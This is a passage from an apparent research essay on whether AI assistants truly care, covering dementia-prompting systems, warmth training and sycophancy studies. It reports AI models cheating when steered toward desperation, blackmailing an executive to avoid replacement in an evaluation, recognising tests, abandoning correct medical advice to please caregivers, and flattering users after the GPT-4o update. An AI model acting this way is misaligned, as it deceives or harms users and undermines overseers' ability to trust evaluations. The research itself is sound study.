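It is a fair reply to the claim that trained kindness can never be care, but it doesn't show that current training teaches the right thing. Maya grew up with her father and had to live with what happened to him, while the people who rate a model's answers usually see only the answers. The reply that pleases them is usually also the one that helps the user, so we can't tell from their ratings which of the two a model has learned to aim for. The steering results also suggest that the role is not very secure, since a small push towards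 desperation made the model cheat every time on one task. But people also do things in desperation that they would otherwise never do, and nobody can raise a person's desperation by a measured amount to compare.

### Tests that would separate valuing from modelling

An experiment could settle more of this than an argument about actors. Researchers would first check that a model can predict what harms someone, then test whether it prevents that harm when doing so brings it no advantage. Suppose an assistant has an hour to finish Maya's tax return and is scored only on the return. Among her papers, it finds that two of her father's new medicines are dangerous together. If it can explain the danger when asked but finishes the return without mentioning it, it has modelled his interests without valuing them.

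The researchers could vary the conditions one at a time. They could make a warning take so much time that the assistant would fail its task, or tell the assistant that nobody will ever read the record of what it did. They could also make the right action look unkind, so that Maya would rate the assistant badly and never learn why it had acted. A model that aimed at approval would help less often in this last case, while one that aimed at her father's good would help about as often as before. The researchers should use dangers that no safety rule mentions, because a model can follow a rule about medicines without any regard for the patient.

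Researchers have run parts of this programme. In the blackmail test, the assistant faces replacement, and leaving the executive alone means giving up a possible way to prevent it. The unsteered model did not blackmail him in 78 percent of runs of the scenario in the table. But its typical reasoning was that it had too little evidence about what he was planning and that the emails needed no reply, so its restraint may have had little to do with concern for him or his family.

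The model faced milder pressure in Mishra and colleagues' medical cases, where good advice meant disappointing the caregiver. Claude Sonnet 5 first gave the right advice but usually then gave in, so the patient's interests apparently counted for less in those cases than the caregiver's wishes. This is the most direct evidence so far that a current model can understand what is good for someone and still stop recommending it.

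Sofroniew and colleagues also had Claude choose between pairs of 64 activities. Being trusted with something important ranked far above helping to defraud elderly people of their savings. Before its assistant training, the model had mostly similar preferences but was less averse to harmful activities, so training moved its stated preferences in the intended direction. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the model gave up nothing by turning down a fraud. Steering with the "hostile" vector while the model read about an activity made that activity less attractive to it, and steering with the "blissful" vector made it more attractive.

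It is harder to test how a model would behave unobserved, because capable models often recognize a test. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an early version of Sonnet 4.5 for the blackmail experiment, because the finished version treated the scenario as a possible test so often that it never blackmailed anyone. Good behaviour in such a test may show only that the model has inferred what the testers want. No one can safely test what a model would do if it could really take control, but researchers could give it increasing freedom in a detailed simulation and watch for the point at which its behaviour changes.

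Steering might get around part of this problem without researchers having to hide the test. They could look for the model's representation of harm to Maya's father, weaken it, and see whether the model still warns about his medicines. They could do the same with its representation of Maya's approval. If the warning depended on her approval and hardly at all on the harm, the model would be protecting her opinion of it. If the warning depended on the harm, even when giving the warning put the model at a disadvantage and nobody would thank it, the model would care about him in roughly Frankfurt's sense, whether or not it felt anything.

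## Whether emotional warmth makes help better or worse

Maya can't see how an assistant represents her father's interests, but she notices how it talks to her. If it gently tells her that she is doing her best, she may find its advice easier to follow. The warmth may also comfort her without leaving her any better off, or make the advice worse. Researchers have studied all three possibilities, but mostly in separate experiments, so an assistant that made people feel better in one study may not have given them better help.

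### A machine that helps people wash their hands

Some of the earliest work on fitting help to a person's emotions was for people like Maya's father. People with dementia often forget the next step in a simple task. In the 2000s, Alex Mihailidis, Jesse Hoey and others in Canada and Scotland developed COACH, which tracked people washing their hands through a camera above the sink and prompted them when they got stuck. COACH could not determine with certainty which step someone had reached or how responsive they were, so it kept a probability for each possibility and used these to choose whether to wait, give a simple prompt, give a more specific one, show a video or call a caregiver.

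COACH, a system that prompted older adults with dementia through handwashing, had no model of emotion. An actor recorded its prompts in the tone of a professional caregiver, and in some of them the actor told people they were doing great. Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues (2008), in *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*, tested it with six residents of a care facility in Toronto. Each resident washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks, alternating between two weeks without COACH and two weeks with it.

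With COACH on, the five residents with moderate dementia completed an average of 4.9 of the five steps without human help, compared with 4.4 when it was off, and needed 0.6 interactions with the caregiver per wash instead of 1.7. The gains shrank when the researchers took COACH away and returned when they brought it back, so practice probably doesn't explain them.

But the caregiver's role changed too. She stayed in the room and prompted residents as usual when COACH was off, but when it was on she waited in the hallway unless COACH called her or she saw a reason to step in. Some residents may have done more for themselves because nobody did it for them. The five residents completed about 45 more steps in total with COACH on, but completed only 25 steps in response to its prompts. The prompts therefore seem to explain little more than half of the improvement.

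Residents ignored most of the prompts. One woman regularly forgot the soap and would use it only when a person told her to. Another sometimes told COACH to shut up when it prompted her to do something she had already done. Hoey and his colleagues came to suspect that the tone of the prompts was part of the problem.

### How BayesAct chose its tone

In *Affectively Aligned Cognitive Assistance Using Bayesian Affect Control Theory* (2014), Lin, Czarnuch and colleagues combined the hand-washing assistant with BayesAct, a program that models feelings and identity. They thought one person might find a prompt too bossy while another might prefer firm instructions.

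BayesAct is based on affect control theory, a sociological theory in which people judge every identity and action by how good, powerful and active it seems. Researchers measure these judgements in surveys, on scales from −4.3 to 4.3. A nurse scores 1.65 for goodness, 0.93 for power and 0.34 for activity, while a patient scores 0.9, −0.69 and −1.05. If a nurse ignores a patient, she seems less kind and less powerful than people expect a nurse to be. "Deflection" is the gap between expectation and impression. It is over 15 when the nurse ignores the patient and 1.5 when she comforts him. According to the theory, people dislike deflection and act to keep it small.

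BayesAct assigns probabilities to the ways a person might see himself and updates them as he acts. At the sink, it treated hands held far apart as a sign that he felt powerful, and fast movements as a sign that he felt active. Its camera could not show whether he was pleased or upset, so the program left that out. It then chose the next step and the manner of prompting that would best fit his identity. For example, someone who thought of himself as powerful would get a more deferential prompt.

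An animated character gave the prompts and could deliver each of six instructions in five ways, including bossy, motherly and bored. Lin and colleagues asked 27 people to rate the 30 videos for goodness, power and activity. The system played the video whose ratings were closest to the intended manner. In one test, it began by saying it was glad the person was there and asked her to turn on the water.

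That person was an actor. In the first of Lin and colleagues' two tests, she moved faster and held her hands further apart than in the second. The system's prompts in the first test were less powerful (0.32 on average, compared with 0.66 in the second) and more active (0.75 compared with 0.08), as the theory recommends. But the researchers had also given the system different starting beliefs about her, close to "elder" in the first test and "lonesome elder" in the second, so her movements may explain only part of the difference.

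An earlier paper, *Affect Control Processes* (2013), tested BayesAct's hand-washing prompts only in simulation. A simulation that assumes tone matters can't show that tone matters to real people. In the model Lin and colleagues describe, a prompt that causes high deflection is likely to confuse the person, so a program that keeps deflection low will do well.

Later plans also involved caregivers. *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* (2019) describes two projects, EMOTEC and VIP, developing virtual assistants based on BayesAct. An assistant might remind a caregiver that a new resident used to be a teacher and may respond better to questions than to orders. The paper argues that emotional and social reasoning stays relatively intact in dementia, so a mother may not recognize her son but still remember how being with him should feel. Such reminders seem promising because they would help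 Maya talk to her father instead of doing it for her.

There still seems to be no published trial comparing a fixed tone with an adaptive one for people with dementia. The University of Waterloo's page about the emotional hand-washing system describes testing as work in progress, and its videos show the student who built it. Other work on prompting has continued. *Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia in Completing Activities* cites a review of 30 studies of prompting systems, and *The Relief is Amazing* describes a seven-day test in which one person with advanced dementia received reminders in a personalized human voice.

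The right tone would plausibly help, but COACH's mistakes suggest that accuracy should come first. COACH gave 152 prompts that nobody needed, and a motherly voice would not have made them useful. Of these, 107 told people to use the soap, and more than half of those came after the person had finished washing.

### Who people think wrote the reply

There is much more evidence about whether people like warm replies. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people. Participants read about someone's good or bad experience and compared an AI system's replies with people's replies. They rated the AI replies as more compassionate, even when trained crisis responders had written the human replies and even when the researchers told participants who had written each reply.

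In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Perry and colleagues (2025) report nine studies that seem at first to show the opposite. The 6,282 participants described emotional situations of their own. An AI system wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Participants found the same kind of reply more empathetic and supportive, and had more positive feelings after reading it, if they thought it came from a person. They valued it less if they suspected that the person had used AI to write it.

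These findings are compatible because the two teams made different comparisons. Ovsyannikova and her colleagues compared texts by different authors, and readers rated the AI system's texts higher even when they were labelled as AI-written. Rubin and her colleagues kept the source of the text the same and changed only the label. Readers can rate a reply higher because it is well written and still rate it lower than they otherwise would because they believe a machine wrote it. Festor's readers did not rate texts lower when they were labelled as AI-written, but they were judging advice to someone else.

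The label mattered most in Rubin's studies when a reply emphasized sharing the person's feelings or caring about them. This makes sense, because Maya can value an accurate description of her situation whoever wrote it, but a claim to feel sad for her means little if nobody feels sad. If an assistant showed understanding without claiming to share her feelings, its replies would probably lose less of their value when she remembered they came from an AI.

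Both sets of experiments can show what caused a difference in ratings, since the researchers controlled the texts or the labels. But people gave most of these ratings soon after reading, and a reply that sounds compassionate may not help anyone over the following week.

### Therabot

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth, 2025) reports a trial of a chatbot called Therabot with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half had access to Therabot for four weeks, and the rest were on a waiting list.

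Among people with depression, symptom scores fell by about 6.1 points in four weeks with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the drops were 7.9 and 4.2 points. People with anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder also improved more with Therabot. Users rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

Because the researchers assigned people at random, access to Therabot very probably caused the extra improvement, but it is much less clear that its warmth did. Therabot also taught techniques from established therapies, and people who know they are getting treatment often improve more than people who know they are waiting for it. Staff also supervised the conversations, which an ordinary chatbot company would not do for each user. To measure the effect of warmth, researchers would need to compare Therabot with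 a version that taught the same techniques in a plain tone.

### Loneliness and dependence

People can enjoy a chatbot's company and still become lonelier or come to rely on it too much. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 2025) examined this by asking 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The study randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

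The chatbot's voices at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent on it than text did, but this advantage faded among heavy users. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent than those who chose their own topics. Overall, the heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and they socialized less with other people.

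The researchers did not assign people to use the chatbot more or less, so the finding about heavy use may reflect lonely people choosing to talk to it more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been. The engaging voice comes closest to a test of warmth, and it was not clearly harmful. But four weeks is a short time for the mutual influence that Kirk and colleagues worry about, and Maya may be looking after her father for years.

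A warm reply can also affect how someone treats other people. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) summarizes a 2026 *Science* study by Cheng and others, which examined 11 models and included three experiments with 2,405 people. When a chatbot validated users' behaviour in a conflict, they became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they preferred that chatbot.

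This result is worrying for families. Suppose Maya has shouted at her brother for missing a visit. An assistant that told her she had every right to be angry might please her but make it harder for her to ring him. Yet the harm in this study came from agreeing with people, and an assistant can be warm without doing that. It could tell Maya that her anger is understandable and ask whether her brother knew how much she was relying on him.

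### What warmth training did to accuracy

The best-known study of whether warmth itself makes models less accurate comes from the Oxford Internet Institute. It first appeared as a preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026).

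The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply as if it came from the user's "closest and most supportive friend", keeping all the facts but expressing empathy, offering reassurance, validating the user's feelings and saying "we" more often. They then trained two sizes of Llama, a Mistral, a Qwen and GPT-4o, all now old, on the rewritten conversations.

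To check that the models had become warmer, Ibrahim and colleagues used a program that estimates whether a text is more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" or "The stranger said". People also confirmed that the new replies seemed warmer. The researchers then asked the original and warm versions the same questions on four subjects.

| Subject | Rise in wrong answers after warmth training (percentage points) |
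|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The error rate rose by 7.43 percentage points overall. The original models gave wrong answers 4 to 35 percent of the time, so the relative increase was large, about 60 percent on average. The paper's abstract mentions rises of 10 to 30 points, which can't be the average on ordinary questions. In a press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmer chatbots were "up to 30% less accurate", which confuses percentages with percentage points. A model whose accuracy falls from 90 to 60 percent, for example, loses 30 points, which is a third of its accuracy.

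### Sadness and mistaken beliefs

The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew when users revealed something about themselves. When users said they were sad, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals'. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. But when users expressed admiration for the model, the gap narrowed to 5.24 points.

The researchers also added mistaken beliefs to the questions, such as a user's remark that London must be the capital of France. The gap was then 11 points, and it rose to 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion. This combination is the worry in Maya's case. She might write late at night that she feels awful because her father missed his heart pill, and that she supposes she should give him two in the morning. She would especially need the assistant to correct her then, because she would be less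 able to check the answer herself.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations for the rise in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the rise in errors only slightly, from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

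The most informative control trained models on the same conversations in a cold style. The preprint reported this for two models, and the *Nature* version added GPT-4o. Changes in error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13, depending on the model and the conditions, so training on these conversations did not by itself make the three models much less accurate. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, also increased errors, but less consistently.

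Since the researchers changed the training and kept the questions the same, the experiment can show that this training caused the errors in these models. It shows less clearly that a friendly tone caused them, because the warm rewriting also taught models to validate people's feelings, and they may have learned to validate people's opinions too. A designer might be able to train a model to validate feelings without validating opinions.

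### A challenge from a neutral control

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, October 2026) disputed this explanation. Shi and colleagues argued that the experiment needed a version trained on the same conversations with no change of tone, to separate the effect of the warm rewriting from the effect of the conversations. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three small models on the original replies and, separately, on warm versions. This table averages the changes across the three models.

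| Test | Change after training on original replies (points) | Change after training on warm replies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| Trivia | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| Medical knowledge | −5.0 | −5.3 |

On average, the warm models did no worse than those trained on the original replies. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem was the training data, which was long conversations very unlike the short factual questions in the tests. But the results varied by model. On trivia, Llama and Qwen each lost 4 points more when trained on the warm replies, while DeepSeek lost 9 points fewer.

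Both teams could be right about the models they tested. Shi's three models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The only model of that size in the Oxford study was also the only one that lost general knowledge. The Oxford team tried cold training only on larger models, which may cope better with unfamiliar data. Shi's team also used about ten times as many conversations, and it tested for common falsehoods with two-option multiple-choice questions, which give a model less room to soften an answer than free text does.

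Some of Shi's other results agree with the Oxford findings. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o-mini, another old model, to be warm in every reply, its accuracy on trivia fell from 73 to 62 percent. The same instruction halved Llama's accuracy on medical reasoning but greatly improved its mathematics, perhaps because a detailed prompt led it to reason more carefully. Warmth can probably make some models less accurate, but these experiments don't show how large the effect is in current assistants.

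Emotional messages can also lead a model to leave a question unanswered. Shi's team added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions. Before any extra training, Llama's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43 to 29 percent, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering. If Maya asked in a panic which of her father's pills to stop, she would need an answer about the pills. On a test of honesty, however, the models more often stood by what they believed to be true when the messages were emotional.

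### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, after users complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI admitted that the update had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI, the update added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Results from automated tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

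Several things changed at once, so this episode can't show how much the ratings contributed. But it fits Cheng's finding that people prefer a chatbot that validates them. It also shows that a company can't rely on users to notice the problem, because they may like the worse version. According to a document cited in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), OpenAI has since used a reward signal in training that targets sycophancy.

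### Training for honesty and warmth together

Shi and colleagues tried to avoid this drawback by teaching models when to be warm. They used 4,803 training examples that resembled the tasks in their tests. Replies about mathematics, logic and law were direct, replies to people seeking agreement were firm, and replies about medicine or safety were professional. Only the replies to people who wanted emotional support, about a sixth of the examples, were warm.

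The results were mixed. Llama resisted sycophancy in only 9.6 percent of cases, up from 3.7 percent. Qwen's honesty score rose from 0.31 to 0.51, but Llama's and DeepSeek's fell. Llama also became worse at writing code. Models trained to be warm everywhere usually sounded more empathetic than those that had learned to vary their tone.

This method separates warmth and accuracy more than it combines them. Maya's message about the missed pill is both a medical question and a cry for help, so a model that had to choose between a professional and a warm tone would meet only part of her need. Shi's team assigned a tone to each data source rather than each message, and they acknowledge that many real questions need a mixture.

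Shi's team also tried reinforcement learning with a reward based mainly on empathy, and to a lesser extent on the length and quality of the reply. Empathy rose, while factual recall and honesty fell. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single run with one small model, but the reward did little to encourage accuracy. The team suggests a reward that scores empathy and correctness together, and leaves this for later work.

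Ibrahim and colleagues make a similar suggestion and add that models could learn from examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. They call it an open question whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty. AI companies already train their assistants to be kind as well as truthful, but they also change many other things during training, so we can't tell from the finished assistants how much training for one quality weakens the other.

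Researchers could test this directly by training one copy of a model on replies that correct people kindly and another on the same corrections in a plain tone. A kind reply might tell Maya not to double the dose and to ring the pharmacist before giving her father anything more, and add that missing a pill is an easy mistake after a week like hers. If both copies corrected mistaken users equally often, including when the users were sad, researchers could then give both copies to carers and see which copy's advice the carers followed.
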